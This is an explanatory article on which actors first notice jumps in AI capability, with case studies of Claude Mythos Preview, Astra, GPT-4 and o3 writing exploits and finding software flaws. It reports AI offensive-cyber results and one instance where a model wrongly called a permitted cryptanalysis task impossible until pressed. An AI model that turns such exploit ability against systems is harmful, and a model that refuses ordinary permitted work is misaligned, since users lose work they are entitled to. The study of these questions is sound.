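# Who first notices a jump in AI capability: developers, evaluators, users or governments

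## What counts as noticing a capability jump

A capability jump happens when artificial intelligence (AI) models improve at a task by a large amount compared with the earlier trend on that task. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that companies train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can also translate, write software and solve mathematics problems. Developers don't program these abilities in directly, so they and everyone else who uses a model have to find out what it can do after it is trained. The first to find out may be the developer (the company or group that trained the model), an outside researcher, a customer, an evaluator whose job is to test models, a government agency, or someone whose software was attacked with the model's help.

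Whoever first notices a new ability decides who else hears about it and how much time they get to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a reporting system for the United States in which "finders" of a dangerous ability report it to a central office. The office passes the report to "defenders", such as government agencies, to give them as much time as possible before the public hears. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the government, and together they use the model to find and repair the weak points. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. If a criminal group had noticed the ability first, attackers would have had that year to exploit the weak points.

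### Large compared with what?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of abrupt progress in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years early it came. It extrapolates the old trend to find when that trend would have reached the new level, then counts the years between that date and the actual one. It classes ten to a hundred years of progress at once as a moderate discontinuity, and a hundred or more as a large one. Language models have far too short a record for those classes, but the same calculation works for them. Suppose scores on a test have risen five points a year, and a new model, released six months after the last, scores twenty points higher. At the old rate that gain would have taken four years, so it came three and a half years early.

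Whether a result counts as a jump depends largely on which trend line one extrapolates. If progress was already speeding up, a curve fits the old scores better than a straight line, and the same twenty points look less surprising. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether a model was a jump, as they have over Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the developer Anthropic.

A person or organisation notices a capability jump when they have evidence of the capability and recognise what the evidence shows. An engineer who scrolls past a strange line in a log file may have evidence of a jump but has not noticed it.

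### Why abilities seem to arrive suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that abilities appear abruptly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Size here mainly means the amount of computing used in training and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. On a set of simple sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, the sharp rise came only at 68 billion.

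An example from Wei and colleagues shows that even developers can badly misjudge what larger models will be able to do. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google later got above-chance results by building PaLM, a much larger model of the same broad design.

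In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the way researchers score models can create an apparent jump in capability. Consider a hypothetical ten-step task that fails if any step is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5, but the completion rate rises more than fivefold, from about 11% to about 60%.

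Small tests make the effect worse. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with a hundred attempts will probably record no successes, and the ability will look absent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how scoring affects apparent jumps, using GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Performance on longer answers leapt when they scored each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted how many digits were off. When they added many more test problems, even the small models did better than chance under the strict scoring. They also found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They concluded that some claimed abilities are mirages, but that their results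 do not prove real jumps cannot happen.

Scoring rules probably account for many of the published jumps, but not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already conceded that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual gains, but pointed out that knowing this did not let anyone predict the size at which an ability would appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on two large exam-style tests with two continuous measures, one of them the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Scores still began to climb only once the model's overall prediction error in training had fallen below the same level as before. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the measure of emergence that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their BIG-Bench count, because four models of rising size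 that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet its threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, but its models are small, so it is weak evidence about the systems people use.

In any case, a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring is no illusion to somebody who needs the whole task done. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic around and ask how long a task a model can complete half the time. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the model never repairs a mistake, the answer is

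*H* ≈ ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

That gives about 3 steps at 80% reliability, 14 at 95%, 69 at 99% and nearly 700 at 99.9%. The last improvement, of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times longer. The formula is a simplification. In the paper's experiments, which had models keep a running sum over many turns, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that had made errors became more likely to make others. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect. The best model tested in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, could execute over 2,100 steps in one turn, against 432 for the runner-up.

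The same improvement in a model can look gradual to its developer and abrupt to its customers, because the developer can read off the model's probabilities and test it at many stages of training, while customers see only finished answers from occasional releases. Outsiders may be unable to check whether the improvement was actually gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, could not rerun their tests on PaLM and two other models because the developers kept those models private. But the developer's advantage holds only for tasks it has thought to measure. Nolfi (2023) points out in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* that a model's overall prediction error follows a predictable curve with size, but the particular abilities that come with it need not.

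### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

Even a developer that runs many tests may miss a capability if its elicitation is poor. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer promises to fine-tune the model (train it further on narrower material), search for better prompts, run several copies together and connect whatever tools help most. The effort is supposed to match the resources of a likely attacker. The assessors gave this 75%, partly because the policy omits the developer's assumptions about attackers' resources.

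The standard matters because a test can prove that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing a hundred times whether a model will lie. One lie shows that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it didn't lie in those situations. A model that lied 3% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of answering honestly all hundred times.

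Laboratory work suggests that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts trigger it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. For part of training, the models failed when prompted normally but produced small blue circles when the researchers adjusted their internal values directly. These were toy models, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to large ones. Large language models show a similar pattern in their outputs. Many BIG-Bench scores rose steeply once researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, a kind of prompt that ordinary users helped discover.

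A capability overhang is a set of abilities that a model already in use has but that nobody has yet drawn out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the term to GPT-4 at its release in March 2023, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that the rest of the world would discover it over the coming years. A jump in what people can do with AI can therefore happen without a new model, because someone may find a better prompt or build a better tool for a model that has been on sale for months.

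The phrase "capability overhang" has since picked up another meaning. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), written for OpenAI, uses it for the gap between people who make good use of AI and everybody else. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, uses it for the gap between what AI can do and the value organisations get from it. Both gaps concern adoption, since a company can leave an ability unused even when its competitors know about it. Only Clark's 2023 sense concerns abilities that have yet to be noticed. The two senses are related, though. Clark (2025) observes in his newsletter, *Import AI 438*, that seeing what current systems can do takes curiosity, money and spare time, which most people don't have much of.

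### Five dates, and five answers to "who was first?"

People who argue over who noticed first are often talking about different events. Consider an invented case.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 2 February. Unlike earlier models, it can write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. The company's tests cover only short coding exercises, so nobody there knows about this ability. On 10 March the company lets a few dozen firms try the model. On 20 March an engineer at one of them, a bank, asks the model why an old file-compression library keeps crashing, and it gives her a program that takes over her test machine. She had asked older models the same question, so she recognises that the ability is new. She writes to the volunteers who maintain the library, and on 25 March they alert the national cyber agency. On 2 April an independent evaluator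 reports that the new model exploited eleven of the twenty flaws in a test and its predecessor exploited none. A newspaper publishes the story on 15 April. A week later the developer releases the model to everyone and says in its announcement that the ability came up in testing.

| Event | Date | Who was first | Days after the model existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model exists | 2 February | The developer, without knowing it | 0 |
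| Someone notices | 20 March | A user | 46 |
| A government knows | 25 March | The cyber agency, through the maintainers | 51 |
| Someone verifies the finding | 2 April | An evaluator | 59 |
| The public knows | 15 April | A newspaper and its readers | 72 |

An actor's noticing delay is the time from when the model first exists to when that actor notices the jump. It was 46 days for the engineer and at least 51 for the agency. The developer's head start, the period when only it and the firms it chose could use the model, lasted 79 days, but for more than half of that time the developer did not know how capable the model was. A historian who had only the launch announcement would credit the developer with noticing the jump first.

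Real dates are less clear than these. Training produces a series of intermediate versions, any of which might already have the ability. If the ability only appears with a tool that someone builds in June, people can tell only in hindsight when a capable model first existed. Verification is also a matter of degree. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a claimed jump is stronger if it survives a change of scoring rule, a separate look at easy and hard questions, different prompts, and an examination of the mechanism inside the model. The evaluator in the invented case did none of these checks. Its comparison of two models on twenty problems was enough to alarm an agency but provided rather little evidence of a trend.

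Legal and commercial concerns can also lengthen the gaps between the dates. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, reports that companies hesitate to tell governments about test results because they fear leaks and damage to their reputation. Some finders also face legal risk, because checking whether a model can do something illegal may itself be a crime. They may wait months before telling anyone what they noticed, or never tell anyone.

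### The actors and their overlaps

The same proposal lists four kinds of finder: developers, evaluators under contract to them (its example is METR, a private testing organisation), independent security researchers, and evaluators inside governments. It adds that members of the public test models after release. Intelligence agencies also belong on the list, because they may learn of an ability by watching rivals or attackers, without testing any model themselves. So do software maintainers and attacked organisations, which see the effects of the ability's use, sometimes before they know that an AI model was involved.

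Developer, evaluator, user and government are roles, and one body can fill several of them. The UK AI Security Institute is both an evaluator and part of a government, so when it notices a jump, an evaluator and a government have noticed it at the same time. A state hacking group that rents a commercial model is both a user and part of a government, but it is unlikely to warn the ministry responsible for defending hospitals. A developer's employees use their own models for daily work and may find an ability that the company's formal tests missed. An outside specialist who tests a model before release depends on access granted by the developer, often on the developer's terms. When assessing a claim to have been first, it therefore helps to know what access the finder had to the model and whom they were free to tell, as well as which role they held.

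## The case that developers notice first

Developers can use a new model before anyone else, so they are well placed to notice a capability jump first. The best-documented example comes from early 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits for flaws in widely used software.

### The argument from early access

During training, and usually for some time afterwards, only the developer and those it chooses can run a model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the world's most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, a stage they call internal deployment. They expect companies to keep a growing number of systems there, perhaps permanently, because a model that speeds up a company's own research gives it an edge over competitors. In *When AI Builds AI*,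 a report on a July 2025 workshop that included researchers from leading AI companies, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that staff often start using new models for their own work before release. Staff also know their models' strengths and weaknesses better than outsiders do, so they are good at choosing tasks the models can handle.

The companies with the most computing power also tend to train the most capable models. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) concluded that large investors tend to reach new capabilities first, even as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. Smaller groups become able to afford models as good as last year's best, but the large investors benefit from the same improvements and move on to something better. If one company spends a hundred times as much as another, and training becomes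 ten times more efficient for both, the larger company still has a hundred times as much effective computing. This favours the leading companies rather than developers in general. A small company may be the first to see what its own new model can do, but someone elsewhere has probably already seen another model do it.

Computing power matters less for testing a model that already exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main technical account of the model's hacking ability, reports that a thousand runs over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. Those runs produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw. Many universities, banks and criminal groups could afford that, but they didn't have the model.

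Developers also see evidence that they never publish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company took snapshots of the model throughout training and kept a version without safeguards. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive. It also interviewed the people behind the advances that produced the model and asked whether earlier AI models had done much of the work. They said no. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence on the question, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

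### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. It was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered it only to selected partners for finding and repairing software flaws under Project Glasswing.

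Some details had already leaked because Anthropic had left draft documents exposed in its web publishing system. According to the website AI Productivity, someone alerted the company on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) still described the model as unreleased on 29 July, so Anthropic and its chosen partners had a head start of at least 155 days over the public.

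When Anthropic noticed the jump is harder to establish. Carlini and colleagues describe their findings as the work of the past month, which points to early March. Also in March, with Mythos Preview already in use inside the company, Anthropic wrote publicly that its previous leading model, Opus 4.6, was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was true of Opus 4.6, but anyone who took it as a guide to what the best AI could do would have underestimated it and had no way of knowing. Either Anthropic had not yet noticed the jump, or it had and was not ready to say so.

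The most striking test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox web browser. When Anthropic first asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this a formal test, giving each model five attempts from each of 50 groups of crashes, 250 in all. To pass, the model had to copy a secret file, which the browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs programs in web pages) should never allow. Mythos Preview passed 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, reports this as 72.4% full success, or 84.0% including partial control.

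The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real browser. The engine ran without the sandbox that normally confines it, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Nearly all of the 181 successful attempts also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

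All-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the jump in the Firefox result but can't easily account for all of it. If an exploit takes ten independent steps and Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 250 attempts, or 0.8%, its reliability per step would be about 62%, against about 97% for Mythos Preview. If the exploit takes thirty steps, the figures would be about 85% and 99%. On either assumption, the chance of failing at a given step fell more than tenfold between the two models.

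A second test measured partial progress. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that feeds software random input to expose flaws. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where input enters the software. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and got no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten targets, all fully patched.

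| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| OSS-Fuzz, levels 1 and 2 | Crash a program | About 250 to 275 crashes | 595 crashes |
| OSS-Fuzz, level 5 | Take complete control of a program | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn a known flaw into an exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |

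The jump was in turning a software flaw into a complete attack, and Anthropic saw it because its tests covered that step. An evaluator who had run only CyberGym, a public benchmark, would have seen a solid improvement and no reason for alarm.

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, this case is more informative than one where a developer trains a model for a skill and then checks that the training worked. But Anthropic was already looking for this ability. A team whose job was to test models for hacking skill had been measuring exploits for months.

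The team also had Mythos Preview search real software for zero-day vulnerabilities. These flaws were previously unknown, so the model could not find them by remembering a published solution, as it might in a test on old flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that it found some in every major operating system and web browser. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

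Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports weaker results from a larger check of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so they upheld the serious rating for only 69% of the real flaws. The two checks measure slightly different things, but the April sample probably made the model's judgment look better than it was.

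Later tests support the claim that Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits jumped. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives results on two benchmarks that academic researchers released in the weeks after the announcement. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21, and no other model did so on any of them under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, which has 898 repaired flaws, it succeeded on 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's creators received the full transcripts and verified the results.

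### Big Sleep and Astra

In November 2024 Google reported that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its security and AI researchers, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine that runs on most phones. SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown flaw of that kind in widely used software.

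Big Sleep is weaker evidence than Mythos Preview that developers notice first. Google was already selling access to its Gemini models, so its advantage probably lay in the tools and expertise it built around a model, which others could have built too. A team in a US government competition had come close earlier in 2024, when it used AI to find a less serious flaw in SQLite. Google's researchers said that find inspired their own search.

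OpenAI suspected a jump in the capability of its Astra model before it was sure of one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. By its own account, OpenAI suspected the jump at least 27 days before those customers could use the model. Its first statement does not strictly count as noticing, because the company had some evidence but had not yet decided what the evidence showed.

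### Developers find what they look for

A developer's staff can examine only a small part of what a general-purpose model can do, and they start with what they understand. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on flaws in how programs handle memory, partly because such flaws are easy to verify and partly because the team had long experience with them. That choice was sensible, but it left other kinds of flaw less thoroughly explored. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points to industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software. Little of this code appears in models' training data, and models are likely to handle it worst without help. An attacker who knew one of these fields well could use Mythos Preview to probe systems that Anthropic's engineers lack the knowledge to examine.

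Tests that reveal one jump tend to become the standard way of looking for the next. Anthropic was still reporting results on Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz for the models it released in September 2026. Reusing the same tests makes models easy to compare, but it won't reveal a different kind of ability.

Mythos Preview had at least one major ability that took Anthropic longer to report. On 28 July, 154 days after internal use began, the company published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Neither currently threatens anyone's data. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the complete HAWK attack works on a small challenge version of the scheme, and that the AES attack remains infeasible in practice.

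Anthropic's staff had to work to draw this ability out. When a researcher first asked the model to improve on the known attacks against AES, it replied that this was impossible, and the researcher had to press it to continue. A tester who accepted that first answer would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. The model found its main idea after about three days and several hundred million tokens (fragments of text) of output. Anthropic says the person who ran the HAWK experiment had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the kind of mathematics that HAWK uses.

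Defenders of the case for developers can point out that Anthropic still noticed first, but hardly anyone else was in a position to try. If the model had been on general sale in April, an academic cryptographer might have asked the same question months earlier. Restricting access makes a developer more likely to notice a new capability before anyone else does, but it also makes early discovery less likely.

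Developers also do not always know what their own models are doing. They have learned of some harmful incidents involving those models only after the affected organisations noticed them.

### Developers gain from impressive claims

A company that announces its model is dangerously capable is also advertising it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complains that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. The post flatly denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures whose details it won't release.

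The objection is strongest against claims about finding flaws. Anthropic itself wrote in April that Opus 4.6 and rival models were already extremely good at this, and that many software projects could find hundreds of flaws with them. Its evidence for a jump is mainly about writing exploits, where the gap on ExploitBench and ExploitGym is too wide for publicity to explain. Mozilla's experience also suggests some improvement in finding flaws. It fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos Preview on Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla was by then looking harder, and at a different version, so the comparison is not controlled.

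Anthropic has also published findings that make Mythos Preview look less impressive. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Insiders with early access can evidently overestimate a model too, so their first reports should be checked as carefully as anyone else's.

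Commercial interest affects how far to believe an announcement more than it affects who noticed first. Confidentiality also made Anthropic's claims harder to check. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the partners' agreements at first limited what they could share, so for the first weeks the public depended heavily on Anthropic's own account of what outsiders were finding. An Anthropic spokesperson said that partners had asked for these protections, and the company relaxed them in May.

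### What outsiders could check

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had not yet fixed over 99% of the flaws the model had found. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so outsiders could not examine most of the evidence.

Anthropic responded by publishing cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string, or write a different document that produces the same string. So Anthropic could publish the string in April and the document later, and anyone could run the function to confirm that the document had not changed. Carlini and colleagues listed fifteen of these strings, for flaws and exploits in browsers, operating systems and other software. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For flaws already reported by 7 April, that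 deadline fell no later than 20 August.

A commitment shows when a company had a document, but not whether the document is any good. As Carlini and colleagues concede, the files could have been empty. Readers could not judge Anthropic's claims until it revealed the files, although the commitments would then let them catch a lie.

Much more has become public since. On 2 November, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws found by all its Claude models over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anyone can now look up records of some of these flaws, in software as important as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. The dashboard also has a ledger of 7,349 hashes, but it does not link them to the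 fifteen from April and uses a longer type of hash, so readers cannot tell from the ledger alone whether Anthropic kept that particular promise.

The disclosures have not satisfied the critics. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the programme since its launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he pointed out that the ledger, first published on 22 May, was not updated until early September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed by 9 November, along with about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. The 217 is well below Anthropic's 629, probably because VulnCheck counted entries in the ledger, which covers only part of the total.

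These figures are better evidence of how useful Glasswing has been than of whether the model's abilities are real. Repairs may be slow only because volunteer maintainers have too much to do, and Anthropic says some asked it to send reports more slowly. A duplicate is usually a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Withdrawn findings are stronger evidence against the model, but they make up about 1% of the total.

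The dashboard has a more serious limitation as evidence for the April announcement, because it combines Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models and counts flaws found rather than exploits written. It is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models find many real flaws, but provides very little evidence of the sudden improvement in exploiting them. Outsiders still have to judge that improvement mainly from the May benchmarks and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, all of which came after Anthropic had noticed it.

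## The case that outside researchers and users notice first

Most models are released to the public, and people outside the developer have then found abilities that its published tests had missed. Some were researchers testing a model on purpose, while others were playing games or were simply curious. Outsiders could not have been first to notice Mythos Preview's abilities, because Anthropic did not let them use it.

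### The argument from breadth of use

A general-purpose model may be good at far more tasks than its developer can think to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls exhaustive testing nearly impossible and says users have got models to do more than their developers expected. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of the things a model can do.

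A large group of users is more likely than a small team to find a rare ability. Suppose a model shows a surprising ability on one prompt in a million. A team that tries ten thousand prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a million users who send ten prompts each will see it about ten times in total. OpenAI's ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

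This calculation treats prompts as random, but a developer's testers choose theirs much more carefully. Somebody also has to recognise a jump in capability when they see it. Users can do so if they bring problems from their own work that they have already tried on older models.

Bowman (2023), who worked at both New York University and the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a company paying to train a new model is "buying a mystery box" because it cannot forecast the model's particular skills. He concludes that developers have only limited awareness of what a model can do when they decide whether to release it, and that no known method of testing can rule out surprises.

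New abilities are hard to detect partly because models are sensitive to wording. Bowman points out that a model will often fail a task when asked one way, then succeed consistently when someone rephrases the request. Many users together will try more phrasings than any test team. But Bowman also warns against reading much into a single success, because the model may have memorised the answer, or the person reporting it may have picked the best of many attempts. Users are therefore better at finding possible abilities than at confirming that a model has them.

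Users also build things that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways people improve a model after release, such as fine-tuning it on specialist data, connecting it to a calculator or search engine, and making it one component of a larger program. Years after GPT-3's release, one user also found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. This was a fault rather than an ability, but it shows that some of a model's behaviour can go undiscovered for years.

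Anderljung's and Bowman's papers carry some weight as admissions because many of the people who wrote them worked for developers. But a company that sells access to its models benefits from the idea that only wide release can reveal what they do. Both papers date from 2023, and developers now test much more before release. The argument therefore needs support from actual discoveries.

### Researchers who tested released models

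GPT-4 had been public for about 13 months when academic researchers showed that it could attack real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave the model a web browser, web search, a command line, a file editor and a way to run code. A model that uses tools like these to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. The program connecting the model to its tools was only 91 lines long.

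The researchers tried the agent on 15 known flaws in open-source software, including website plug-ins, Python packages and a tool for isolating programs from one another. In the main test, the agent could read the published description of each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%, at least once in five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Two widely used security scanners also had no success, though the researchers could not run them on every flaw.

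When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in five cases, so it also had difficulty exploiting flaws it had found.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the difference between the models look larger than it was. GPT-4 took about 24 actions per attempt on average. If every action had to succeed, and each succeeded or failed independently, a 40% success rate would imply about 96% reliability per action. A model that got each action right 80% of the time would complete only about one attempt in 200, so it would probably have scored zero in this test's 75 attempts. Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's performance may be an emergent ability, but say this needs more investigation.

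The delay was also shorter than 13 months if counted from the release of the version the researchers used. They give its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as 6 November 2023. OpenAI released an updated model called GPT-4 Turbo that day, and its prices match the ones they quote, so they probably mistook the release date for the cutoff. If so, they published about five months after the model they tested came out. They could not have finished the full test much sooner, because the newest of the 15 flaws became public in mid-March 2024.

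Within two weeks, Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, noting that most of the flaws were familiar types found in web software. Such flaws are usually much easier to exploit than memory flaws in a browser or an operating system. The agent could also search the web, and the researchers withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request, so readers cannot rule out that the agent sometimes found a ready-made attack online.

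Even so, the finding went beyond what OpenAI had published. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, the company reported that outside experts had found the model poor at building exploits. Those experts had tested an older version, and Fang and colleagues got much better results by adding tools. They also noticed that their agent did much better than one that other researchers tested around the same time, and guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference.

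Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a follow-up from the same research group, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues used teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had described to the agents. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored about half that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks models can complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and adds that two later models substantially exceeded that trend.

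#### A flaw in the Linux kernel

A single specialist can notice a lot with a very simple setup. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes an experiment with o3, which OpenAI had released 36 days earlier. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had been examining the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that shares files over a network, and had already found a flaw there by hand. He used that flaw to test o3, giving the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and asking it 100 times to look for flaws of the same type. He used no agent or tools.

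o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and produced 28 false reports. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. The gap between 8 and 3 could easily be chance, so these counts are weak evidence of a jump, even though Heelan calls o3 "a leap forward".

Heelan was more impressed by his next test, in which he gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but another report described a similar flaw that he had not known about. Finding it required working out how two simultaneous connections could interfere with each other. The flaw was real, and *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, links to the kernel's repairs. While reading the report, Heelan also realised that the repair he had proposed for the flaw he found himself was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier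 reports had pointed out the same weakness.

Heelan could recognise the discovery because he knew this code well. He estimated that o3 gave about one correct report for every fifty false ones. Amateurs have had some success with AI in mathematics, but an amateur who received Heelan's reports would have struggled to pick out the correct one. Having a million users makes this sort of ability easier to notice only if a few of them are experts in the right field.

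#### Outsiders who build the tests

Outside researchers also create the tests that developers later use to look for jumps. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The largest earlier comparable set had 200 tasks. A model receives the code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input must crash the original program but not the repaired version, so a computer can mark the answers. Anthropic and other developers have since adopted the test, and it supplied one of the comparisons between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

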